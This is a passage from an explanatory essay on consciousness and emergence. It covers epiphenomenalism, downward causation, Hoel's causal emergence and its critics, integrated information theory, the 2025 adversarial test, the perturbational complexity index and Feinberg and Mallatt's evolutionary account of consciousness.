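- Shades of red and temperatures fall into an ordered series, but the physical states that underlie pain in different species do not.
- Anyone who knows that a thing is scarlet can infer that it is red by logic alone, whereas inferring pain from the states of nerve cells requires knowledge of the laws of nature.

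The second reason is especially important for strong emergence. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, so we cannot ask what scarlet would do without red. But if only a psychophysical law connects the brain state with the pain, the brain state could occur without the pain if the law failed. If closure is true, the hand would still withdraw, so the pain would make no difference. Yablo's approach therefore helps weak emergentists much more than strong emergentists who accept closure.

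In *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi separate causation from physics more sharply. They argue that physical laws describe how one state follows another but do not distinguish cause from effect. They therefore describe the same system in two ways. In the causal description, the system's large-scale state acts on its parts through a feedback mechanism. In the physical description, physical states alone determine what happens next.

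This may be a useful way to model control in the brain, and it shows that closure depends on an assumption about causation as well as on physics. But it doesn't show that experience makes a difference. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi take no position on what ultimately exists or on how experiences feel.

### Giving up effects

Epiphenomenalists accept that pain is real and distinct from the brain state, but deny that it causes anything. Their view is compatible with everything physicists and physiologists have observed, because it makes no predictions about how brains behave. A strong emergentist can therefore be an epiphenomenalist without contradicting physics, and Chalmers has expressed sympathy with this option.

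Besides James's argument, epiphenomenalists face a problem with people's reports of their experiences. When the cook says "that hurts", the brain produces the words, and on this view the pain contributes nothing, so the cook would have said the same thing without feeling anything. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll points out that in Chalmers's physically identical world without experience, philosophers would write the same books about the mystery of consciousness and insist just as sincerely that they were conscious. If the same processes produce people's reports in our world, Carroll argues, those reports are poor evidence that anything non-physical exists.

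An epiphenomenalist can answer that people know about their pain by having it, not because it causes them to report it. That may explain why the cook is certain of being in pain. To explain why the cook's words are true, the epiphenomenalist must also appeal to a law that pain occurs whenever the brain produces such words.

### New powers in the brain

Other strong emergentists hold that experience has effects and reject causal closure. Broad's trans-ordinal laws would allow a living body to do things that nobody could deduce from the laws governing its parts. The neurophysiologist Roger Sperry applied a similar idea to the mind, holding that "subjective mental phenomena" influence and govern the traffic of nerve impulses. Philosophers call this downward causation, because something at the level of the whole brain acts on the cells and molecules that make it up.

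Carroll's *Consciousness and Downward Causation* (2016) explains the appeal of downward causation. Electrons might obey laws that include feedback from higher levels, such as whether an electron is part of a conscious creature. Consciousness would then have effects of its own, and natural selection could favour it for them.

Carroll thinks physicists already know enough to make this very unlikely. The particles in a brain obey what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity in the form that applies when gravity is weak. Given the complete state of some matter, its equations determine how that state will develop, apart from the random outcomes of quantum measurements. Carroll gives three reasons to think that it holds inside brains:

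- **Energy:** Experiments have confirmed the theory for collisions in which particles exchange up to 100 billion electron volts (a small unit of energy). The chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100. Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of more than a billion.
- **Locality:** In the theory, only the fields at a particular point directly affect what happens there. An electron therefore follows the same equations in a rock as in a brain, and a law that responded to the organisation of the whole brain would break this rule.
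- **Undiscovered forces:** Any unknown field strong enough to affect neurons should already have shown up in experiments.

Carroll says that new laws are possible, but that anyone who proposes them should state them exactly. For example, the charge or mass of an electron might depend on whether it was in a conscious brain. Energy would then not be conserved unless something else made up the difference. Or experience might slightly change the odds of random quantum events. This would not require any detectable push, but it would still contradict the rule physicists use to calculate those odds.

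The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder makes the same objection more bluntly in *What is emergence?* (2020), arguing that strong emergence would mean that some objects behave in ways that conflict with the Standard Model. Readers objected that nobody has derived the behaviour of large objects from that theory. Hossenfelder replied that no such derivation is needed, because although physicists cannot calculate from the Standard Model how high-temperature superconductors work, these materials consist of particles that obey it, so their behaviour must follow from it.

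Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, hold that strongly emergent consciousness would require electrons in a brain to depart from what physics predicts. This applies only to emergent properties that affect matter, not to psychophysical laws that add experiences while every particle still behaves as physics predicts. The objection from physics therefore does not count against epiphenomenalism.

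### Has anyone tested physics inside a living brain?

Defenders of new powers can reply that the evidence against such powers comes from systems unlike living organisms. Particle physicists usually study a few particles at a time, and Carroll concedes that their data don't strictly rule out laws that apply only to complex collections of particles. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright goes further, arguing that the basic laws of physics are known to hold only in small, carefully shielded systems like those in laboratories.

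The philosopher Philip Goff adds that neuroscientists know too little about the brain to rule out new powers. In *Putting Consciousness First*, he writes that they understand the basic chemistry of neurons and a fair amount about what large brain regions do, but very little about how neurons produce those functions. One pixel in a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. Goff also denies that emergent powers would require changing the Core Theory. The theory could fully describe what particles contribute, while whole brains contribute something more.

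The idea behind this last point is reasonable, since a magnet that lifts a nail doesn't refute the law of gravity. Gravity still pulls on the nail. But Goff accepts that someone who used only the Core Theory to predict how the particles in a brain move would sometimes be wrong. Whether this counts as changing the theory or adding to it, the prediction is that matter moves differently in conscious brains, and so far nobody has observed this.

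The lack of such observations is not conclusive, because nobody has checked the movements of individual particles throughout a working brain. Goff is also right that a brain scan could never reveal a small deviation. But to move a hand, a new power would have to change which neurons fire, by affecting how charged atoms cross cell membranes or how the molecules that control their passage open and close. Physiologists have studied these processes in detail and explain them with ordinary physics and chemistry. They would probably have noticed a large effect, although they might have missed a slight bias spread over many cells.

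The gap in the evidence therefore allows for new powers but gives no reason to believe in them. McLaughlin thinks emergent forces would be consistent with the general form of physical laws, but finds "not a scintilla of evidence" that they exist. The case for them rests on philosophical arguments that experience is not physical and on the conviction that experience must do something. Someone who finds both very compelling may reasonably keep looking. Goff suggests looking for brain functions that the electrical and chemical activity of the cells cannot fully explain. Finding such functions at the front of the brain but not at the back would also help settle where in the brain consciousness occurs.

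### Wholes that constrain their parts

Biologists often say that wholes influence their parts, usually without meaning anything that conflicts with physics. Ellis, in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), cites the physiologist Denis Noble's principle of "biological relativity", according to which no level of causation in living things is privileged, so the cell influences its molecules as much as the molecules influence the cell. For example, some bacteria switch genes on or off depending on how crowded their population is, so a property of the whole population changes the chemistry of each cell.

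The details make this less mysterious, because every step is ordinary chemistry. Each bacterium releases signalling molecules, and in a dense population enough of them build up to affect the bacteria's genes. Sperry's example of a wheel that carries its molecules along as it rolls downhill is similar, because the forces between the molecules, gravity and the push of the ground explain where each molecule goes.

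Kistler compares this sort of influence to a railway line. The rails don't determine how fast the train goes, but they limit where it can go. Yet the rails are also made of atoms and guide the train by pushing on its wheels, so a complete description of all the atoms would include this constraint. Downward causation in the stronger sense would require some particles to move contrary to the laws for particles, even after accounting for the state of every particle in the system and its surroundings.

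Writers on complex systems have tried to find a middle position. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* discusses how Emmeche and colleagues divide downward causation into strong, medium and weak kinds. In the strong kind, a living cell changes its molecules and makes them specifically "biological". In the medium kind, the whole can't change the laws, and the obvious objection is that the whole then has no downward power of its own.

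Kistler suggests that chaos might give mental states a larger role. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so quickly that nobody can predict its distant future from measurements of its parts. If the brain is chaotic, a decision might explain a later action that no measurement of the neurons could explain. That would be a good reason to keep psychological explanations. But the standard examples of chaos obey deterministic equations, so the parts can determine what happens even when nobody can predict it.

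Ordinary influence by a whole may still be enough for evolution. Kistler's best example is haemoglobin, which consists of four chains of amino acids. Attractions between the amino acids make each chain fold, and the four folded chains fit together into a shape that picks up oxygen in the lungs and releases it in the tissues. No single amino acid can do this. Across species, only nine of the roughly 140 positions in the chains have the same amino acid in every haemoglobin. Evolution has changed most of the sequence and kept the shape, so it makes sense to say that selection favoured the shape, even though the amino acids determine it completely. Selection could have favoured pain in the same way if the organisation of the brain determines pain as the amino acids determine the shape. Chemists can explain how the folding produces that shape, but nobody has yet given a comparable explanation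 of how neurons produce pain.

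## Measuring whether a whole does more than its parts

Haemoglobin can carry oxygen but none of its amino acids can do so alone, so it is obvious what the whole adds. This is much less obvious for a brain, and several groups of researchers have tried to define the contribution of a whole mathematically. Their measures apply to anything whose parts change over time, from a few logic gates to a monkey's cortex. Some researchers only want to know when a large-scale description is worth having. Others think the right measure would also show which systems are conscious.

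### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that a coarse description of a system can capture its causes better than a complete one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this with "effective information". The experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and records what it does next. Intervening in this way, as in a randomised trial, separates what a state does from how often it happens to occur. Effective information is the average difference between the effects of each state and the effects of all the states taken together. For a system with *n* states,

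EI = (1/*n*) × Σ D(effects of state *i* ‖ average effects)

D for a state is a sum over all possible outcomes. Each term is the outcome's probability from that state, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the outcome's average probability across all states. Effective information is highest when every state leads reliably to an outcome that no other state produces, and zero when all states have the same effects.

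One of Hoel's examples is a system with four states. From any of the first three, it goes at random to any of those three, including the one it is in, and once in the fourth it stays there.

| State now | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
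| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

State 1 gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, compared with an average of 1/4, so its difference from the average is log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. States 2 and 3 give the same figure. State 4 makes one outcome certain, compared with an average probability of 1/4, so its difference is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The effective information is the average across the four states, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

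If we group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call the fourth state B, A always leads to A and B always leads to B. Each outcome has an average probability of 1/2 across the two starting states, but knowing the starting state makes the outcome certain, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the complete one, and Hoel calls the increase "causal emergence".

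The increase is possible because effective information depends on both the number of states and how reliably they lead to distinct effects. The four-state system achieves only 41% of its 2-bit maximum, while the grouped system, with two states, achieves all of its 1-bit maximum. Hoel compares grouping to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct signals so that each arrives intact.

Effective information can be higher at a coarse level even in a system without randomness. Hoel also describes such a system, a network of six logic gates in which many different states lead to the same next state. Its effective information is 2.43 bits gate by gate and 3 bits at the best coarse level.

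### Where the gain comes from

Hoel presents causal emergence as a challenge to the assumption that the most detailed causal model of a system is always the best, and so as a reply to Kim's exclusion argument. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that Hoel changes the starting conditions between the two measurements. If states 1 to 4 are equally common, A is three times as common as B, but Hoel's calculation for the coarse description makes A and B equally common.

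The four-state example shows how much this matters. The table shows how much information the present state carries about the next under each description, using the same starting conditions for both.

| Starting conditions | Information using states 1 to 4 | Information using A and B |
|---|---|---|
| States 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally common | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A and B equally common (states 1, 2 and 3 have a chance of 1/6 each) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

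Neither row shows a gain. Hoel's increase comes from comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one. Aaronson points out that a gain within a row is impossible, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to, and so can predict the future at least as well as someone who knows only the group.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies that each scale needs its own interventions. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light tries it on and off, and it would be absurd to weight the two positions by how many atoms each involves. This is a good reason to treat A and B equally when studying A and B, and it may help scientists choose a scale to work at. But it doesn't show that the coarse states do anything that states 1 to 4 don't already do.

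The choice of grouping raises a separate problem. Jansma and Hoel note in *Engineering Emergence* (2025) that a system with only eight states has 4,140 possible groupings, most of them useless. Grouping parts of a computer at random, for example, could produce nothing but noise. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's 2016 article, adds that interventions on grouped states can be ambiguous. Hoel allows groups whose members behave differently, and for such a group "put the system in A" has different effects depending on how the experimenter does it. The four-state example avoids this ambiguity because states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically.

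Hoel has since replaced effective information, partly because it missed some cases that look like emergence, such as eight states that form two groups of four, with random movement inside each group. The new measure is determinism plus specificity, minus one. Determinism is high when each cause has a predictable effect, and specificity is high when different causes have different effects. The score rises from 0.41 to 1 when states 1, 2 and 3 are grouped.

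Hoel argues that gains of this kind persist under different starting conditions, and in the four-state example they do. Even when A is three times as common as B, the coarse description scores 0.81 and the detailed one 0.41. But both descriptions carry 0.81 bits about the next state. The scores differ because the new measure divides this by the most that the states could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The coarse description is more efficient, but it doesn't predict anything that the detailed one doesn't.

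The revision also improves on the 2016 theory, which picked out a single best scale as if the others did nothing. The new theory measures what each scale adds to the scales below it, and Jansma and Hoel extend this to every possible grouping. In one of their six-state systems, the detailed description scores 0.63, a poor grouping lowers this to 0.13, and a good one raises it to 0.84, so the measure can separate natural groupings from arbitrary ones. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, also found gains at coarse scales with more than a dozen other measures of causation, so the effect doesn't depend on one formula.

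Causal emergence disappears, however, if every detailed state has exactly one successor and one predecessor. The equations of classical mechanics have this property, and so do those of quantum mechanics between measurements. Hoel replies that scientists never model the whole universe, and that any smaller model has noise from outside. That is true of every model of a brain, but it means the amount of emergence depends partly on what the modeller leaves out.

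Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, concludes that Hoel has found a good measure of when a higher-level description is more informative, but not of new causal powers. Any intervention on the group is also an intervention on its members, and redescribing the system doesn't change it. This seems right, and it makes causal emergence a kind of weak emergence that has little to do with experience. In 2021 Klein, Hoel and colleagues analysed protein interaction networks from more than 1,800 species and found that informative coarse scales were more pronounced in eukaryotes than in bacteria and archaea. Eukaryotes include single-celled organisms such as yeast, so this finding is about complex cells rather than multicellular life specifically.

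### Information that no single part carries

Another approach looks for synergy, which is information that several parts provide only together. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a pair of eyes. Information that both eyes supply is redundant, so a person still has it with either eye closed. Information that only one eye supplies, such as the far edge of the visual field on that side, is unique to that eye and is lost when it closes. Stereoscopic depth is synergistic because neither eye can supply it alone.

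Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, define emergence in terms of synergy over time. A large-scale feature is emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that the parts, taken one at a time, do not. A simplified version of one of their examples uses two lamps. If the number of lit lamps is even, a second later either both or neither will be lit, at random. If the number is odd, a second later exactly one lamp, chosen at random, will be lit.

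Watching only the left lamp doesn't help to predict what either lamp will do next. Watching both lamps doesn't help to predict the left one either, but it does reveal whether the next number of lit lamps will be even or odd. Rosas and colleagues call this "causal decoupling", because the evenness predicts only itself. They contrast it with "downward causation", in which a feature of the whole predicts what a particular part will do. This would happen if the left lamp came on whenever the previous number was even, while the right lamp came on at random.

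Neither case involves the sort of downward causation that conflicts with physics. The definition requires that someone who knows the state of every part can predict the future without also knowing the large-scale feature. The lamps are surprising only to someone who considers them separately, and anyone who treated the pair as a single part with four states would find no emergence. Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence in their sense is always relative to a choice of parts. They also say their theory is about prediction and is unrelated to strong emergence as Chalmers defines it.

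Calculating synergy is very difficult for large systems, so they offer a simpler test. Measure how much a feature *V* reveals about its own future, and subtract what each part *X* reveals about it separately:

Ψ = I(*V* now; *V* later) − Σ I(*X* now; *V* later)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the lamps, Ψ is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A positive result shows that the feature is emergent, but a negative one is inconclusive, because if several parts carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times.

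Conway's Game of Life passes the test. Rosas and colleagues aimed pairs of patterns such as gliders at each other on a grid of 225 cells, ran the rules for 1,000 steps, and obtained a Ψ of about 0.58 for the types of pattern present. Since gliders are a clear case of weak emergence, a positive Ψ doesn't require anything stronger. A simulated flock of ten birds also passed, but only when the birds avoided each other moderately. They circled in lockstep with no avoidance and scattered with too much.

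They then analysed recordings from 64 electrodes on the brains of macaques reaching for food. They trained a program to predict the position of a monkey's wrist from the recordings, and tested whether this prediction was an emergent feature of the brain activity. They found that it was emergent over intervals of up to about a fifth of a second. This is evidence that the brain codes movements in patterns spread over many sites, which neuroscientists already had other reasons to believe. Because the test covered only the position of the arm, it doesn't show whether the monkey feels anything.

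Hoel objects that mutual information in recorded data reflects how varied the data happen to be, so it measures prediction and not causation. Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's method needs assumptions that real systems rarely satisfy. Both criticisms are fair. A causal measure requires putting a system into all its states, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Integrated information theory

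Effective information originally came from the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who used related ideas to build a theory of consciousness. Most theories begin with the brain and ask how it could produce experience. Integrated information theory (IIT) goes in the other direction. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from the fact that experience exists, and then list five properties that they think every possible experience must have:

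- **Intrinsicality:** it exists for the one who has it.
- **Information:** it is specific, a white wall and not a blue one.
- **Integration:** it is a single whole. Nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right half.
- **Exclusion:** it is definite, containing the room in view but not the wall behind one's head.
- **Composition:** it has structure, such as a body lying on a bed in a room.

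They call these axioms. Each has a matching "postulate", a requirement on whatever physical thing has the experience. That thing must affect itself, in a specific way, as one irreducible whole with definite borders and an internal structure. The theory has no other requirements, so the thing need not have neurons or be alive.

To test whether a system is irreducible, a researcher would calculate how precisely its present state fixes its previous and next states, and then how much of this precision would disappear if the connections between its parts were cut. The system's integrated information, or φ, is the precision lost at the cut that does the least damage after adjusting for the cut's size. Two people in separate rooms form a system with a φ of zero, since a cut between them loses nothing.

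A second quantity, written with a capital Φ, is the sum of the integrated information of all the groups of parts that make a difference to the system and of the relations among those groups. According to IIT, Φ is the quantity of consciousness, and the whole structure of groups and relations is identical to the experience. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are sympathetic to the theory, argue in *Integrated information theory* that a single number cannot capture how conscious someone is, and would replace Φ with several numbers.

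The exclusion postulate determines where one conscious thing stops and another starts. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. A neuron may have some integrated information of its own, but it has no experience if it belongs to a system with more. The same rule prevents a crowd from having an experience in addition to those of its members. Strangely, it also implies that if engineers gradually connected two brains, two people would suddenly become one when the joined system's φ exceeded that of either brain. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion reasonable but admit that, unlike the other axioms, it is not obvious from introspection.

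The derivation of the postulates is also open to doubt. Even if every experience is a unified whole, it doesn't follow that its physical basis must be unified in the same sense, just as an experience of red doesn't require red neurons. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step as an inference to a good explanation rather than a proof, so support for the theory has to come from its results.

### Conscious grids and unconscious networks

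Some of those results are hard to believe. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes that two earlier versions of the theory counted a photodiode, a simple light sensor, as minimally conscious. In the current version, a flat grid of simple units, each connected to its neighbours, has the kind of structure that IIT identifies with an experience of space. Any group of adjacent units forms an irreducible whole, because splitting it always cuts a connection. These groups overlap as the regions of a visual scene do.

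Barrett and colleagues consider this an achievement, because no other major theory explains why space feels extended. But in 2014 Aaronson argued that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while performing a trivial calculation. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and replied that intuition is a poor guide to whether something is conscious.

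In integrated information theory (IIT), a network in which signals travel only from input to output has a φ of zero, whatever its size. Its first layer affects the later ones, but nothing in the network affects the first layer, so the network doesn't act on itself as a whole. According to IIT, such a network could recognise faces or hold a conversation and still have no experience. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues objected that, for any network with feedback, engineers could in principle build a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time, including the same reports about its experiences. IIT implies that the network with feedback may be conscious and the one-way network not, but no experiment that relies on reports or behaviour could confirm this.

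IIT therefore conflicts with the claim that experience needs living matter, and it comes close to panpsychism because it implies that a photodiode can be conscious. Under IIT, complexity in the ordinary sense is also not enough for experience, so a grid might have an experience while a far more capable machine might have none.

Nobody can check these verdicts by measuring Φ in a real object. Barrett and colleagues stress that Φ has never been calculated for any real physical system and isn't even well defined for one. The result depends on how the researcher divides the system into units, on the length of a time step, and on what counts as a state of a unit. Under IIT, the right choices are the ones that give the highest value, so a researcher would have to try them all. The number of possible cuts is also huge, since even 20 units can be divided into groups in more than 50 trillion ways.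 Researchers who report integrated information in a brain have calculated a simpler quantity that they hope behaves like Φ.

### The 2025 adversarial test

Only 15% of experiments on consciousness ended up challenging a theory, according to a review cited in *Consciousness science*. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium organised one between IIT and global neuronal workspace theory, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

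Workspace theorists think information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can use it. They expect the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to play a major part. Supporters of IIT expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex, where the connections are more grid-like.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. They pressed a button for certain targets, so that researchers could separate seeing a picture from having to respond to it. The laboratories recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients.

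| Question | Prediction from IIT | Prediction from workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | At the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas carried the category of the picture, but only the back reliably carried the direction it faced |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture; the front responded when it appeared but mostly not when it disappeared |
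| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some brief synchrony between frontal and visual areas |

Each theory failed at least one test that its own supporters had accepted. The missing synchrony is a problem for IIT, which holds that experience requires integration, although the electrodes covered only scattered parts of each patient's brain and might have missed the synchrony. The missing second burst is as much of a problem for workspace theory, since people notice when a picture vanishes.

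The test was less decisive than its design suggests. Every picture was easy to see, so the test compared different experiences rather than experience with its absence. IIT's predictions were also based on the anatomy of the cortex, not on a calculation of Φ, so another theory that placed consciousness at the back of the brain could have made most of the same predictions.

### Is it science?

When the first results appeared in 2023, news reports described IIT as a leading theory that had done well. More than 100 researchers then signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Many of them expanded on this charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, arguing that experiments like Cogitate's test only loosely related ideas about the brain, while the theory's core claim, that experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects, remains untestable. They also thought it irresponsible to publicise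 on the basis of such experiments a theory that might attribute consciousness to simple circuits or early embryos.

Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that IIT makes predictions about human brains, and that scientists may extend a theory to cases they can't check if it works well in cases they can check. Some people who don't accept IIT also objected to the word "pseudoscience", which suggests astrology rather than an ambitious theory with a weak link to its evidence.

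Barrett and colleagues distinguish two versions of the theory. In "weak IIT", researchers look for links between consciousness and measurable integration in the brain, which is ordinary neuroscience. "Strong IIT" is the claim that experience is identical to integrated information everywhere in the universe. The critics are right that support for the weak version does little for the strong one. But any claim about whether a photodiode is conscious faces the same difficulty, including the confident claim that it feels nothing.

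### Stimulating the brain and compressing the reply

The most useful result of IIT so far is a test for patients who cannot speak or move. A magnetic coil held against the head triggers a pulse of activity in a small patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for about a third of a second. In dreamless sleep, the response stays near the site of the pulse or spreads as a simple wave that is much the same everywhere. In a person who is awake, it travels to distant areas, which respond in different ways.

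The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, measures how widespread and varied the cortex's response to stimulation is. A computer estimates which parts of the cortex responded at each moment, records this in a table of ones and zeros, and compresses the table with an algorithm like those used for zip files. Only a response that is both widespread and varied gets a high score, because local or uniform responses compress well. The score is adjusted for the total amount of activity and ranges from 0 to 1.

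In 2016 Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the index on 150 people whose reports, given at the time or on waking, established whether they had been conscious. They included healthy volunteers and people with brain injuries who could communicate. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. People scored above it when awake or in dreaming sleep, and below it in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia with propofol, xenon or midazolam. Volunteers anaesthetised with ketamine also scored above the threshold; they lay unresponsive but later described vivid dreams.

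The researchers then tested patients with severe brain injuries. Thirty-six of the 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, scored above 0.31. So did 9 of the 43 in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no such signs. Those nine may have experiences that they cannot express, or the test may be wrong about them. We have no independent way to find out, but doctors have good reason to treat such patients as possibly conscious.

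This accuracy is impressive, and it doesn't depend on whether the person can follow instructions. But PCI measures how varied the brain's response is, whereas calculating Φ requires a search for the cut that disrupts the system least. Barrett and colleagues think the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably workspace theory too.

### Anaesthesia in four species

If consciousness depends on integration, drugs that abolish consciousness through different chemical mechanisms should all reduce integration. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, tested this with functional MRI in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. For every pair of brain regions, they measured how much information the regions' joint activity gave about their future activity beyond what each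 region's activity gave separately, and averaged the results across pairs.

Integration fell in all four species and with every drug except one drug combination in mice. In the human volunteers, it rose again when they woke. The most persuasive evidence comes from macaques that were still receiving the anaesthetic while an electrode stimulated the central thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The animals woke and integration recovered, so the earlier fall can't have been just a side effect of having the drug in the blood.

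The 2024 study by Luppi and colleagues had found something similar in people. Integration among regions rich in synergy was lower in 15 volunteers under propofol and in 22 patients with lasting disorders of consciousness. Brain injury and anaesthesia have little in common besides impaired consciousness, which makes it more likely that the change is related to consciousness itself.

However, ketamine was one of the drugs that reduced integration in macaques. People under ketamine often dream, and their PCI stays high. If the macaques were dreaming too, the imaging measure reflected a loss of contact with the outside world rather than a loss of experience. Doses and species differ, so the two findings may not conflict. But animals cannot report their dreams, and nearly all the evidence in other species compares responsive animals with unresponsive ones.

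An average over pairs of regions is also very different from the irreducible whole that IIT describes. The average could stay the same even if the brain's organisation changed. *What it is like to be a bit* similarly points out that the same total of integrated information can consist of different kinds, such as information passing from one region to another or information that the two regions carry only together.

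### Why the number of neurons is not enough

The human cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people remain conscious when it is damaged. Their movements become clumsy and their speech slurred, and the damage can impair thinking and emotion. This suggests that experience does not depend simply on the number of neurons. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and was found to have no cerebellum. She had learned to speak at six and to walk at seven, and had mild intellectual difficulties, but she could describe her symptoms. Damage to a far smaller region of the brainstem can put a person in a coma.

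The difference probably comes from the wiring. The cerebellum has many similar modules that work in parallel, each receiving signals and sending out a result, with little communication between them. Cutting it between modules would lose very little, so IIT predicts a low φ for the whole. The cortex has fewer neurons, about 16 billion, but they are densely connected in both directions over short and long distances. Workspace theorists would expect the same contrast, since the cerebellum cannot broadcast to itself.

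These cases show that the rest of the brain can support experience without the cerebellum, but not that the cerebellum has no experience of its own. If one of its modules had a faint feeling, the person would not know about it and could not report it, because speech depends on the rest of the brain. IIT allows for this, since its exclusion postulate rules out only conscious systems that overlap. The usual conclusion that the cerebellum feels nothing therefore requires a theory as well as the evidence from patients.

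All of these measures are ultimately checked against people's reports. The threshold of 0.31 best separated people who reported experiences from people who did not, using a particular coil on human heads. It does not mark the point at which experience begins, and nobody knows the equivalent threshold for an octopus, which has a differently organized nervous system and gives no reports. Levine raises the same problem with his example of the alien with hydraulic nerves.

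A brain's varied response to a magnetic pulse also does not explain why the person feels anything. Of the theories behind these measures, only IIT is meant to close the explanatory gap, by identifying each experience with a structure of causes and effects. But IIT starts by assuming that experience exists and then infers what physical structure would match it, so it does not explain why such a structure should be an experience at all.

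## Brain features proposed to produce consciousness

The psychiatrist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt start from animals rather than axioms, asking which animals have experiences, what the brains of those animals share, and when such brains first appeared. In 2020 they presented their theory as an account of emergence. Feinberg set out a later version, called neurobiological emergentism, in a 2024 book and again in *Neurobiological emergentism* (Feinberg, 2025).

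### Life, nerves and complex brains

Both versions have three levels, each built on the one before.

| Level | Date in 2020 version | Date in 2025 version | What is new | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | at least 3.7 billion years ago | 3.5–3.4 billion years ago | A membrane, genes, metabolism, a stable internal environment | Bacteria, amoebas |
| Simple nervous systems | 580 million years ago | 570 million years ago | Neurons, reflexes, and in some animals a simple "core brain" | Roundworms, sea slugs, amphioxus |
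| Special neurobiological features | 560–520 million years ago | 560–520 million years ago | Image-forming eyes, sensory maps, large brains with many kinds of neuron | Vertebrates, arthropods, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) |

At the first level, organisms sense their surroundings but feel nothing. Feinberg's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food without steering towards it. When conditions improve, its flagella (whip-like threads) turn anticlockwise and keep the cell moving forward. When conditions get worse, they turn clockwise and pull in different directions, so the cell tumbles and sets off on a new course.

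Neurons made it possible to coordinate a large body because they carry signals quickly, at 0.5 to 100 metres per second. The first nervous systems were probably nets spread through the whole body, as in jellyfish. In some worms the net then thickened at the front of the body, which meets new stimuli first. The resulting core brain adjusts digestion, sets the level of arousal and runs rhythmic movements such as swimming.

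Feinberg and Mallatt think predators led to the third level. Earlier worms fed on scum on the sea floor. Once animals began to hunt each other, natural selection favoured those that could see at a distance, find their way and choose quickly between actions. On this account, consciousness helped by combining sensory information into one picture and marking the things in it as good or bad. It also used a lot of energy, which would explain why clams, protected by their shells, never evolved it.

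### What the special features do

The table gives the features of the third level and the job that Feinberg and Mallatt assign to each.

| Feature | Proposed job |
|---|---|
| Elaborate sense organs | Supply detailed information through image-forming eyes and receptors for touch, hearing, taste and smell |
| Mapped sensory pathways | Keep signals in order on their way through the brain, so that neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring neurons |
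| Specialised regions in a hierarchy | Divide up the processing, with higher regions guiding lower ones |
| Reciprocal connections | Carry signals back and forth between regions, which unites the senses and lets the brain predict events a fraction of a second ahead |
| Valence coding | Marks stimuli as good or bad, so that the animal can rank them |
| Selective attention and arousal | Concentrate costly processing on the stimuli that matter most |
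| Memory | Stores landmarks and the results of past actions |
| Many neurons of many types | Make the other features possible |

Not every map is a map of space. The brain arranges sounds by pitch and smells by the receptors they activate.

They suggest a minimum of 100,000 neurons, with a question mark after the figure. This minimum conflicts with their claim that all arthropods are conscious. The tiny parasitic wasp *Megaphragma* has fewer than 10,000 neurons, so either the minimum is too high or some arthropods are not conscious.

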